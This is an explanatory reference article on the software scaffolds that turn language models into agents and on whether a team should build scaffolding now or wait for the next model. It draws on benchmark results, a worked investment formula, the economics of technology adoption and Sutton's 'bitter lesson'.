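# Building Scaffolding for Current AI Models or Waiting for the Next Model

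## What a scaffold is and what it adds to a model

A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with tools and little human help. The model does the reasoning and proposes each next step, while the scaffold provides the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the memory and the standing instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, together with their models, and other firms write their own for research, customer service or programming. New models arrive every few months, and some can do unaided what older models could do only with a lot of surrounding software, so anyone who writes a scaffold has to consider how long it will stay useful.

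The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from the systems built with them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train other models, describes an agent as a scaffold plus a model, and most of the recent literature does the same.

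### From text to action

A language model receives a text prompt and produces a continuation in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot open a file or run a program. The software developer Willison points out in *How coding agents work* that it also keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chat feels continuous to the user only because the program sends the entire conversation again each time it calls the model.

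A model uses a tool by writing text in an agreed format. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, detects that text and runs the tool. In Willison's example, the instructions tell the model to end its reply with a certain tag, containing the name of a city, whenever it needs the weather there. The scaffold searches each reply for the tag. When it finds one, it looks up the weather and puts the answer into the next prompt.

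A minimal scaffold is little more than this convention inside a loop, with a command line as the only tool. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, build one in about 60 lines of code. Their sample task reads "Help me fix the ValueError in main.py". (A ValueError is the error that the programming language Python raises when a function receives a value it cannot use, for instance an empty string where it needs a number.)

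A user might ask the model to fix an error in a program. The scaffold puts the request into a list, below a short instruction on how to mark a command and how to finish, and sends the list to the model. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and a command that prints the file main.py. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it in a terminal, adds the reply and the printed file to the list, and sends the whole list back. The prompt now includes the faulty code, and the model replies with a command that rewrites one line. The scaffold runs that too. The model's third reply contains a command that runs the program again as a check. If the error persists, the scaffold adds the error message to the list, and the model can use it in the next attempt. Otherwise, the model issues the exit command and the loop stops.

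Commercial agents work in basically the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how each response from the model either requests a tool call, which the software carries out, or contains a final message, which returns control to the user. The main output is often the files the agent changed along the way rather than the final message.

Much of the remaining code in the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues handles errors. The scaffold stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds and passes the error text to the model. If the model's reply contains either no command or two, the scaffold reminds it of the right format. Lieret and colleagues report that an agent this simple can score up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, which put it only a few points below highly optimised agents. The tutorial's examples use models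 from late 2025, and earlier models performed much worse with such a simple loop.

### The parts that builders add

Builders add to the loop because models do some things badly and because a bare command line lacks some useful features. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), lists the weaknesses that matter most: invented facts, a limited amount of text per call, poor memory, sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and a limited ability to check the outcome of long tasks.

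File-editing tools are usually the first addition. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added parts to a minimal scaffold one at a time, starting with four tools that read a bounded stretch of a file, write a file, change a passage and find files by name. A model can do all of this with terminal commands, but it has to get the syntax of each command right, and a careless command can flood the prompt with text. Dedicated tools also give the scaffold more control. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that a terminal command reaches the scaffold as a single string, whereas a dedicated tool sends a structured request that the scaffold can log, block or show to the user for approval. For example, an editing tool can reject a change to a file that someone else has altered since the agent last read it.

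Other additions deal with the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call, input and output together. The loop resends everything, so the prompt grows with every step, and Bolin warns that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. The common remedy is compaction, in which a scaffold waits until the prompt passes a set length and then replaces the history with a shorter version, often a summary written by the model. Hu and colleagues' scaffold first saves very long outputs to disk, leaving only a file path and a short preview in the prompt, and asks for a summary only if the prompt is still too long. Similarly, an agent with a memory folder writes notes to files and reads them back later.

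How well a part of a scaffold works depends on the model using it. Anthropic ran three of its Claude models with the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while with larger budgets Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. The later models are also better researchers, so their gains can't all be credited to better summaries. A memory folder did help Sonnet 4.5, raising its score on the related benchmark BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%.

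Over a long task, an agent can also lose track of what it has done and what remains. A planning list helps counter this. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the model keeps a short list of items and may mark only one as in progress. The scaffold puts the list back into the prompt and adds a reminder when the model hasn't updated it for several rounds.

Subagents save room in the context window by splitting the work. The main agent gives part of the task to a second run of a model, which starts with an empty history and a restricted set of tools and returns a report. The main agent's prompt then includes the report but not the steps that produced it. This makes coordination harder, because a subagent starts with only the information in its instructions. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that this fairly elaborate addition brought a modest gain, improving Opus 4.6's result by 2.8% over the best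 single-agent runs.

A separate evaluator makes up for a model's poor self-checking. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a scaffold with three roles. A planner breaks the task into pieces, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews the progress and either declares the task complete or calls for a revision. The same model can fill all three roles, with different instructions for each. In programming, automated tests can do much of the rater's job more reliably.

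Repeated sampling with selection mainly extends what a model can do, rather than correcting a weakness. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a scaffold can run the same task several times and keep the best result. The most it can gain is the difference between *pass@1*, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, and *pass@k*, the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a certain task and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The scaffold achieves that gain only if it can identify a successful attempt. This is easy when a test suite clearly shows which attempts succeeded, but for an essay or a business plan it may be as hard as the task itself.

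### Scaffolding, training and thinking time

Post-training and inference-time scaling can also improve a model's performance, but they differ from scaffolding. Post-training follows a model's first and largest training run and teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers show the model good examples or reward good outputs, and both methods change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour. Inference-time scaling uses more compute on each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as having the model generate a long chain of intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, and in principle it can improve results without longer reasoning, for instance by supplying a file whose contents the model would otherwise have had to guess.

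In practice, the effect of a scaffold is hard to separate from the effect of extra compute. Repeated sampling, for example, is a scaffold that also uses more compute. Even a small change to the instructions can increase compute use, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) shows. One scaffold in that study asked Codex to report any difficulty it met and then let it continue. This version used more tokens than the plain one in every comparison, and on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more. The extra thinking may explain the higher scores. But the higher cost could equally be a result of success, because an agent that reaches further levels keeps working for longer. A comparison of scaffolds that does not hold compute fixed cannot distinguish between these explanations.

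The boundary between scaffolding and post-training moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick, and developers now train models to do it unprompted. Guo and colleagues say the same shift is happening with planning, tool use, checking and error recovery, which engineers first supplied from outside the model. They expect the scaffold to keep the jobs that training cannot take over, such as providing access to files and controlling permissions.

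In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested how far training a model can replace a scaffold. They put a model with 1.7 billion weights inside a scaffold that generates many solutions to a competition mathematics problem and merges them step by step into one. With 85 calls per problem, the scaffolded model scored 43.6%. They then trained the same model on transcripts of these runs, so that it might do the whole procedure in one call, and its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. In another experiment, on arithmetic, a model that had learned to write out a longer chain of steps matched and then overtook a scaffolded model with a shorter chain.

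Gai and colleagues also offer a reason. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that a network of fixed depth cannot solve every case of a path-finding problem in one pass or with a very short chain of reasoning. A simple search loop can solve every case by giving the network one easy question at a time, because the loop adds computation that the network lacks. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages will not carry over to leading systems. The direction of the result still matters, because larger models and longer reasoning made up for the missing scaffold, and the next model on the market is often larger than the last one or reasons for longer.

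### What a score measures

A test score measures a model and its scaffold together, since the scaffold affects the result. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting an existing model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra compute or light fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could reach. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or too little work on the set-up, and Starace complains that published figures don't separate the two. As a partial remedy, the SWE-bench team supplements its open leaderboard, where any system may compete, by running every model in the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do with better support.

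SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GAIA and BrowseComp come up repeatedly in this debate. People checked each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to make sure it was clearly described and solvable. SWE-bench Pro is a separate set of 731 repair tasks in several programming languages. GAIA has 466 tasks for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty, that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps.

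### Building around a failure or waiting

Anthropic gives a small example of the choice between building scaffolding and waiting for the next model. Its engineers had an agent for long tasks, running on Sonnet 4.5, that tended to stop work too early as its context window filled. They wrote code to clear the window and let the agent start afresh. When they moved to Opus 4.5, the agent no longer stopped early, so the code was no longer needed.

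Any team whose agent fails at a task faces the same choice those engineers faced before the new model came out. It can pay to build code that works around the failure, which improves the agent now but may have to be removed later. Or it can tolerate the failure for some months and see whether the next model still has it. The team has to choose before it knows what that model will be able to do.

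## The build-or-wait choice as an investment calculation

A team can wait for the next model, build a scaffold to last, or build something cheap and plan to delete it. Much of the disagreement among people who argue for these options comes from the numbers they would put into the same investment calculation, though they often seem to disagree about engineering principles. The version below is this reference's own illustration and uses made-up dollar figures.

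### What a scaffold is worth

Suppose a scaffold costs C dollars and takes T months to build. Once it runs, it earns b dollars a month more than the bare model would, after running costs. New models arrive at random, on average λ of them a month, and each leaves a fraction r of the scaffold's benefit, called the *retention fraction*. If r = 0, the next model can do everything the scaffold was for without it. If r = 1, the scaffold helps the new model as much as it helped the old one. The team discounts the future at a monthly rate δ, so with δ = 0.01, a dollar next month is worth about 99 cents today.

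Each new model removes a share 1 − r of the benefit, so with λ models in an average month the expected benefit shrinks at a rate of λ(1 − r). Discounting reduces its present value by a further δ a month. The benefit that arrives t months from now is therefore worth b·e^(−(δ + λ(1−r))t) today. Adding this up over all future months gives the value of a scaffold that is ready at once:

V = b / (δ + λ(1−r))

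Building time delays the first benefit by T months, and new models keep arriving in the meantime, so the team has to multiply V by e^(−(δ + λ(1−r))T). It should build if the result exceeds C.

With C = $100,000, b = $20,000, δ = 0.01 and a new model every six months on average (λ = 1/6), the scaffold has to deliver the equivalent of five months' full benefit to break even. If the scaffold takes no time to build and the next model makes it useless (r = 0), V is about $113,000 and the team should build. If building takes two months, V drops to about $80,000 and the team should wait. If each new model leaves 70% of the benefit (r = 0.7), V is about $296,000 even with the two months of building, and the team should clearly build.

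If building takes two months, the break-even retention fraction, r, is only about 0.17. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the team expects the next model to take over nearly everything the scaffold does. This happened with Anthropic's code for clearing the context window, which had an r of zero because Opus 4.5 no longer stopped work early. But one case is weak evidence of the typical value.

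People who argue for waiting expect r to be near zero and usually expect a long building time, while those who argue for building expect a higher r, or a benefit so large that a few months of it cover the cost. A team that plans to build a scaffold and then delete it accepts an r of zero and tries to reduce C and T instead. Suppose the team writes a rough version in two weeks for $20,000 and gets half the benefit, $10,000 a month. With r = 0, that benefit is worth about $52,000, a profit of $32,000, whereas the full scaffold would lose about $20,000.

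The formula assumes that nobody knows when the next model will come, but a known date can matter a lot. If a model that removes the whole benefit is due in exactly six months, a scaffold that takes two months to build earns for four months and is worth about $77,000, close to the earlier figure. If the same model is due in six weeks, the scaffold earns nothing.

### When a better model makes the scaffold worth more

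The retention fraction can also exceed 1. tianpan.co's *The Two-Speed Roadmap*, a blog post on AI product planning, divides the work around a model into "depreciating" and "compounding" bets. Depreciating bets include prompt chains that make up for weak reasoning and code that repairs badly formatted output. Compounding bets include a company's own data pipeline, connections to systems the model could not otherwise reach, and tests that define a correct result in that company's business. The post argues that a smarter model can do more with customer records but still has to be given access to them. It offers no measurements, but its argument is consistent with Anthropic's compaction tests, in which only the newer models gained from a larger budget.

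An r above 1 breaks the formula. The expected benefit now grows by λ(r − 1) a month, and if that is at least as large as δ, the sum over all future months is infinite. With a model every six months and δ = 0.01, this happens once r reaches 1.06. No real scaffold is worth an infinite amount. The product gets discontinued, the company changes how it works, or the agent already does the task so well that there is nothing left to gain. The calculation therefore needs a last month, H, after which it counts no benefit. Writing k for δ + λ(1−r), the value becomes

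V = b·(e^(−kT) − e^(−kH)) / k

(or b·(H − T) if k is zero). With r = 1.2 and two months of building, the scaffold from the example is worth about $600,000 over two years and about $1.1 million over three. Because the horizon makes such a large difference, anyone who justifies a project with an r above 1 should say how long they expect the growth to last.

Most scaffolds contain parts of both kinds, so a single r for the whole scaffold is an average that may not be accurate for any part. If a team estimated r for each part separately, it could, for example, build the database connection and skip the elaborate planner.

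### Earlier work on waiting for better technology

Economists studied this problem long before language models. Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 paper, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that a firm's expectations about future innovation are an important and neglected influence on whether it adopts existing technology. A firm that expects a better machine soon can have good reason to refuse a profitable new one, though the refusal may look irrational to someone who assumes that the machine won't improve.

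*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys the models that followed and gives an example of delayed adoption. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964. In 1968 the furnaces made up only 12.2% of American steel capacity. One explanation in the survey is that firms wait until a new technology is sufficiently advanced.

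Balcer and Lippman modelled the decision in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984). In their model, a firm faces a stream of improvements it cannot control and revises its expectations as time passes without one. The firm adopts the best available technology once its own has fallen far enough behind. If no advance comes for a while, it may also buy a technology it earlier turned down, even though that technology hasn't changed. Similarly, a team that decided to wait for a new model might reconsider building a scaffold when the release slips.

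*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss 1994) reports some evidence that firms behave as Rosenberg argued. It studied makers of printed circuit boards that had to decide whether to adopt a new process called surface-mount technology. According to Hoppe's summary, uncertainty about technological progress discouraged them from adopting the current version, and firms with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early.

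The version best known to people who work with computers is half a joke. In December 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should go to the beach instead of starting a calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a machine bought today. If the group waits s months, its machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the total time until the result is

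s + N·2^(−s/18)

For a calculation that would take N months today, the first month of waiting shortens the run by about N·(ln 2)/18 months, or 3.9% of N. This saves more than the month spent waiting only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, which is about 26 months. A shorter calculation finishes earliest if it starts now. A longer one finishes earliest after a wait of 26·ln(N/26) months, found by setting the derivative of the total time to zero. For example, a calculation that would take 41 months today should start in a year. It will then run for 26 months and finish about three months sooner than if it started now.

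The rule does not carry over to scaffolds, mainly because a calculation has no value until it is finished, while a scaffold produces value from the day it works. The astronomers in Gottbrath and colleagues' paper lose only time by waiting, but a team that waits for a model loses b in value every month.

A team that waits also loses what it would have learned from building. Running an agent on real work shows which tasks fail and produces test cases, and the team can use both to judge the next model. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, describes a similar benefit from astronomers' hardware. Their purpose-built parallel computer fell behind soon after its completion, when processor speeds quadrupled and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it, but the old machine had made the project's method feasible. Experience can also have a drawback, as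 Hoppe notes in discussing models of learning by doing, because a firm that has become efficient with its present technology has less to gain from switching.

Another difference is that the astronomers buy one machine and have to keep it. If they could have swapped in faster processors every month at no cost, starting at once would never have delayed them. A team that builds a scaffold usually rents its model and can switch when a better one comes out. Only the money spent on the scaffold is sunk, and r determines how much of the scaffold is still useful after the switch.

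### Keeping the choice open

The rule "build if V exceeds C" compares building with never building. The team can also decide later, when it knows more, and economists call the value of being able to do so *option value*.

Suppose that a new model is due in one month and a team is considering the same $100,000 scaffold. There is a 50% chance that the new model will remove the failure entirely before the scaffold is finished. Otherwise the failure will persist, and the scaffold will be worth $296,000 if the team starts today. The expected profit from building now is $148,000 minus $100,000, or $48,000, so the simple rule favours building. But if the team waits a month, it spends the $100,000 only if the failure is still there. Starting late then loses about $17,000 of benefit, so the expected profit from waiting is a little under $90,000. The option to wait is therefore worth roughly $40,000.

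Waiting loses its advantage if the release is far off. If the release is six months away, a team that builds now gets four months of benefit before the new model arrives, regardless of what that model can do. Before discounting, building now is worth about $50,000 more than waiting.

Hoppe reports the same pattern in formal models of adoption. When a firm can adopt only once, adoption makes sense only if the new technology is worth more than the ordinary break-even value. The same is true when the firm can switch technologies a limited number of times.

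Kent Beck, a software developer, applies this reasoning to ordinary programming. "You aren't gonna need it" (YAGNI) is an old rule against writing code for features that do not exist yet. Beck's *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* gives two separate reasons for the rule. Writing code early gives up the option to build the right thing later, and it brings costs forward while pushing revenue back. Beck argues that neither reason depends on how much the code costs to write, so the rule holds even when AI writes code almost for free.

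This argument is persuasive for code that nobody needs yet, but less so for a scaffold that fixes a failure the team has today, because the team would have to live with that failure while it waits. Beck's example has no such loss. Cheap code also weakens the case for waiting here, since the money a team saves by waiting is C. If the scaffold in the example cost $20,000 instead of $100,000, waiting a month and building now would be worth about the same, even with the new model so close.

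Competition can shorten the wait. In one group of models in Hoppe's survey, the first firm to adopt has an advantage and no firm can commit to a date, so each tries to move slightly before the other and the first adoption comes earlier than either would have liked. In other models, firms learn from a rival's experience and prefer to go second. The evidence on new products somewhat favours waiting. A study of 50 markets found that late movers did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Scaffold builders face both pressures, because a company that sells an agent may lose customers while it waits but can also see which designs work for others.

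### How often new models arrive

The six-month interval in the worked example is long by the standards of 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. The gaps averaged 55 days and ranged from 12 to 84 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and its next three models followed at intervals of eight, four and seven weeks. A team willing to switch between developers gets new models even more often.

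The table gives the value of the $100,000 scaffold, which takes two months to build, at the old pace and at a pace closer to the current one.

| Share of the benefit each new model leaves (r) | A new model every six months | A new model every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80,000 | $14,000 |
| 0.5 | $178,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.7 | $296,000 | $91,000 |
| 0.9 | $711,000 | $296,000 |

At the faster pace, a scaffold that keeps 70% of its benefit with each release is no longer worth building. However, a model released two months after the last one will usually change less than one released after six, so r per release should be higher. The result depends on the product λ(1 − r), the share of the benefit lost in an average month. This product is the same whether releases come every six months and leave 70% of the benefit or come every two months and leave 90%, which is why $296,000 appears twice.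 A common mistake would be to take r from a major generational change and λ from a list of minor updates, which would make scaffolds appear to lose their benefit far faster than they do.

Customers also can't always use a new model when they first hear of it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Customers got a comparable model, Fable 5, two months later. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred non-US nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers until July 1. Hoppe's survey reports that news of a discovery can by itself delay the adoption of current technology, and the April announcement was news of this kind. A team that held off in April because of Mythos gave up about two months of benefit before it had anything to switch to, and nearly three weeks more if it had not finished its work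 by June 12.

### The falling price of running a scaffold

Models also get cheaper, which changes b. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis.

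*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Scaffolds that use the most tokens gain the most when tokens get cheaper. One that runs every task ten times and picks the best result might bring in $20,000 a month and use $15,000 of tokens, so b is only $5,000 and the scaffold is hardly worth building. If the same performance costs a thirteenth as much a year later, the tokens will cost about $1,200 a month and b will be close to $19,000. A scaffold that is too expensive to run today may therefore be worth designing now and switching on in a few months.

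But the team generally has to change models to get the lower price. The saving on GPQA Diamond, for example, came from replacing o3 with Luna. The scaffold has to work as well with the cheaper model as it did with the expensive one, which again depends on r. Cheaper tokens also let the bare model reason for longer at the same cost, which may reduce the scaffold's advantage.

Falling prices raise the astronomers' problem again for a single large job, such as sorting an archive of documents. If a team had a fixed monthly budget and had to use one model for the whole job, a 13-fold yearly fall in prices would lower Gottbrath and colleagues' threshold for waiting from 26 months to 12/ln 13, or about 4.7 months. Most teams can switch models partway through, so waiting will not help them finish sooner, but it may save them money if the job isn't urgent.

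The benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and Roodman and Bye warn that they are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. For agents, the most important problem is that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person's approval. A reader who raised this in a comment under their article expects these costs to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. If a scaffold's main expense is the person who reviews its output, b may hardly change when tokens get cheaper.

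## The case for waiting for the next model

People who advise waiting expect a retention fraction close to zero, and some also believe that an old scaffold can limit a new model's performance. Both ideas come from an argument about the history of AI that predates today's agents.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. This is mostly because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same. If it did, adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But when much more computation becomes available, a simpler method that can use it performs better. Sutton had a stake in this conclusion,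 since he helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and in 2019 he worked for DeepMind, whose programs had beaten the best human Go players.

In chess, most researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game's structure. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive, deep search through possible moves, sped up by special hardware. Sutton recalls that many chess researchers took this badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way.

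Go followed about 20 years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and the game's special features. Sutton says this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively at scale. The winning programs also relied on playing against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. AlphaZero, which an article on Econlib treats as a natural experiment, learned both chess and Go this way. It started without human openings or strategy and surpassed earlier systems that had them.

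In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Many entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which calculate what sequence of sounds or words most probably produced a recording. These statistical entrants used much more computation and won. Statistical methods then spread through the rest of language processing over several decades. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used far larger training sets.

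Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes such as generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Modern networks learn from data what to look for. They have only a few built-in ideas, mainly convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

Sutton sees the same sequence in all four fields. Researchers build in what they know, and this always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. Built-in knowledge can delay that breakthrough because it takes up researchers' time, they grow attached to it, and it complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

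### The lesson in agent design

Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, estimates that scaffolding can improve performance by "maybe 10-20%", depending on the domain, but that the next model essentially wipes out the gain (Y Combinator, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, 2026, transcribed by Versolexis). A team can build the scaffold and later rebuild it, or wait a couple of months and get much the same improvement without that work. Cherny advises treating all scaffolding as technical debt, meaning code that somebody will later have to fix or remove. Anthropic sells both the next model and a scaffold that competes with other people's, so it gains when customers take this advice.

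Cherny tells founders to build for the model of six months from now. His example is Claude Code, which he started in September 2024, when the available model was poor at programming. When Claude Code was released the following February, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. Since Opus 4.5, it has written all his code. His team gave the model a command line early on and left out most of the code that would have compensated for its weaknesses. They also kept the product in a plain terminal because they expected any richer interface to be out of date within six months. A product built this way doesn't work well at first. A summary of another interview, *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, includes the advice that start-ups accept subpar product-market fit for six months.

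Ramp, a financial software company, has also removed scaffolding "over and over again" as newer models made it unnecessary, its technology chief, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says in *Office Hours*, a customer interview that Anthropic uses to promote Claude. Ramp now tries to build for what will be possible in three to six months. Anthropic has cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80% for its newest models, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

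*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on agent design, finds the same pattern in the history of agents. In 2023 models could read only a little text at once, so engineers built pipelines that cut documents into pieces and retrieved the relevant ones. In 2024 models could not reliably call tools in a loop, so engineers wrote workflows with a fixed order of steps. In Lance Martin's open-deep-research, for example, a program that writes research reports, a first call to the model divided the report into sections, workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and a last step joined them.

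When models became better at using tools, Martin rebuilt the program with several agents but kept the parallel writing. The agents did not communicate well, and the sections didn't fit together. The reports improved once Martin moved all the writing into a single final step. The old structure had made the new system worse, which amounts to a retention fraction below zero for as long as it stayed in place. A team can always bring the fraction back to zero by deleting such a part, but it first has to notice that the part is the problem.

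METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found in a 2024 test that OpenAI's further training of a model had raised its scores by more than METR's own scaffolding work had. This result also gives some support to the argument for waiting.

### Two companies that threw code away

Browser Use makes software that lets a model operate a web browser. Its first agents wrapped the model in thousands of lines of code. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, co-founder Zunic writes that these agents worked until the team tried to change anything, and that the team eventually discarded them and started again. He objects that planning modules, verification layers and similar additions hard-code somebody's guess about how the model should behave. The model was trained on far more examples than the programmer has seen and may find a better way. Zunic would let it do almost anything in the browser and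 add restrictions only where tests show they are needed.

A few months later the company cut more of its code. Zunic admits in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* that the team had still been wrapping the model's tools. It had written helper commands for clicking, typing and scrolling, and a watchdog program for each of ten ways a browser tab can crash. The replacement, which EarlyTerms' *Browser Harness* dates to April 2026, has about 600 lines. It gives the model direct access to Chrome's low-level control protocol and lets it edit its own helper functions. During one task the agent had to upload a file, found no function for that, and wrote one. When a 12-megabyte file later exceeded the protocol's limit of roughly 10 megabytes, the agent read the error message and sent the file in pieces. The company's main product now runs on this version, according to Browser Use's *Browser Harness*.

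This is good evidence that a capable model can replace a lot of hand-written code, but Zunic overstates it. One post claims that 99% of the work is in the model, yet the company kept several workarounds in the version that post describes. Its agents tended to finish too early, so they had to call a special tool to declare a task complete. The scaffold also kept only the last few browser snapshots, because each could exceed 50 kilobytes and the model lost track of its task as they accumulated. The 600 lines also leave out much of the scaffold, because the newer version runs inside another company's coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which supplies the loop, the file tools and the context management. Zunic was promoting Browser Use's software, and neither post compares success rates before and after the change.

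Octomind's experience is weaker support for waiting, though people often cite it. The company built agents to write and repair software tests using LangChain, a popular library of ready-made components. In Octomind's *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, its engineer Fabian Both explains that LangChain helped at first, in early 2023. The team later wanted agents that could start subagents, or a set of tools that changed during a task. But LangChain offered no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so the team scaled back its plans. In 2024, after using LangChain in production for more than 12 months, it replaced the library with simpler code of its own.

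Octomind removed LangChain to build a more ambitious scaffold, not because a new model had made it unnecessary, and Both's complaint is about other people's rigid abstractions in a field that changes every week. An engineer writing for Microsoft (2024) also withdrew an earlier, unqualified endorsement of LangChain and recommended trying the simplest thing first. Octomind sold tests and had no rival framework to promote, so it had less to gain from its verdict than Anthropic or Browser Use had from theirs. It has since closed for lack of demand, as it announced in *A letter to our users, customers and readers*.

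### Two meanings of "wiped out"

A gain of 10–20% can be substantial. If an agent does $150,000 worth of work a month, an extra 13% is worth about $20,000, the same as the monthly benefit in the previous section's example. But it's unclear from Cherny's estimate how much of that benefit would remain after the next model is released.

Suppose a model completes 50% of a company's tasks alone and 60% with a scaffold, and the next model completes 62% alone. The company can now do better without the scaffold than it did with it. But if the scaffold raises the new model to 72%, it still adds 10 points, so r is 1. The value of r is zero only if the new model stays at about 62% with the scaffold.

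The case for waiting needs the second result. Telling the two results apart requires running both models with and without the same scaffold, and Cherny cites no such comparison. Zunic's stories come closer, because an agent that writes its own upload function gains nothing from a programmer who writes it first. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicts that elaborate memory systems will disappear, but it also reports a result in favor of scaffolding. With the same model, Opus 4.5, Letta Code, a scaffold designed around memory, scored 59.1% and Claude Code scored 41.6%. Because the benchmark rewards memory, the result doesn't show that Letta Code is better in general, but it does show that another developer found a sizeable gain that the makers of a leading model had missed.

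### Scaffolds that spend compute

Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows. A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't learn in the way Sutton means, but it can search, and repeated sampling is a simple example. Sutton's argument therefore supports some scaffolds as well as better models.

A rough way to classify a scaffold is to imagine giving it ten times the compute. A repeated-sampling scaffold makes ten times as many attempts and can do better without any new code. Martin's first workflow would still have divided the report, written the sections and joined them, because its designer had fixed those steps in advance. Many scaffolds combine extra compute with a fixed structure. A system with a planner, an actor and a rater, for example, uses more compute on every task but also imposes its designer's idea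 of how to divide up the thinking.

The game programs themselves contained code of this kind. AlphaZero's search is a hand-written routine that calls a neural network on one position after another and combines the outputs into a move, which is close to the definition of a scaffold. Better networks have not made the search unnecessary, and AlphaZero plays far worse without it. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, also puts a neural network inside a search routine that programmers have refined for many years. Even the machine that beat Kasparov used human chess knowledge to choose its openings and judge positions. The history therefore supports replacing hand-written judgement with computation, but not removing all the code around a model.

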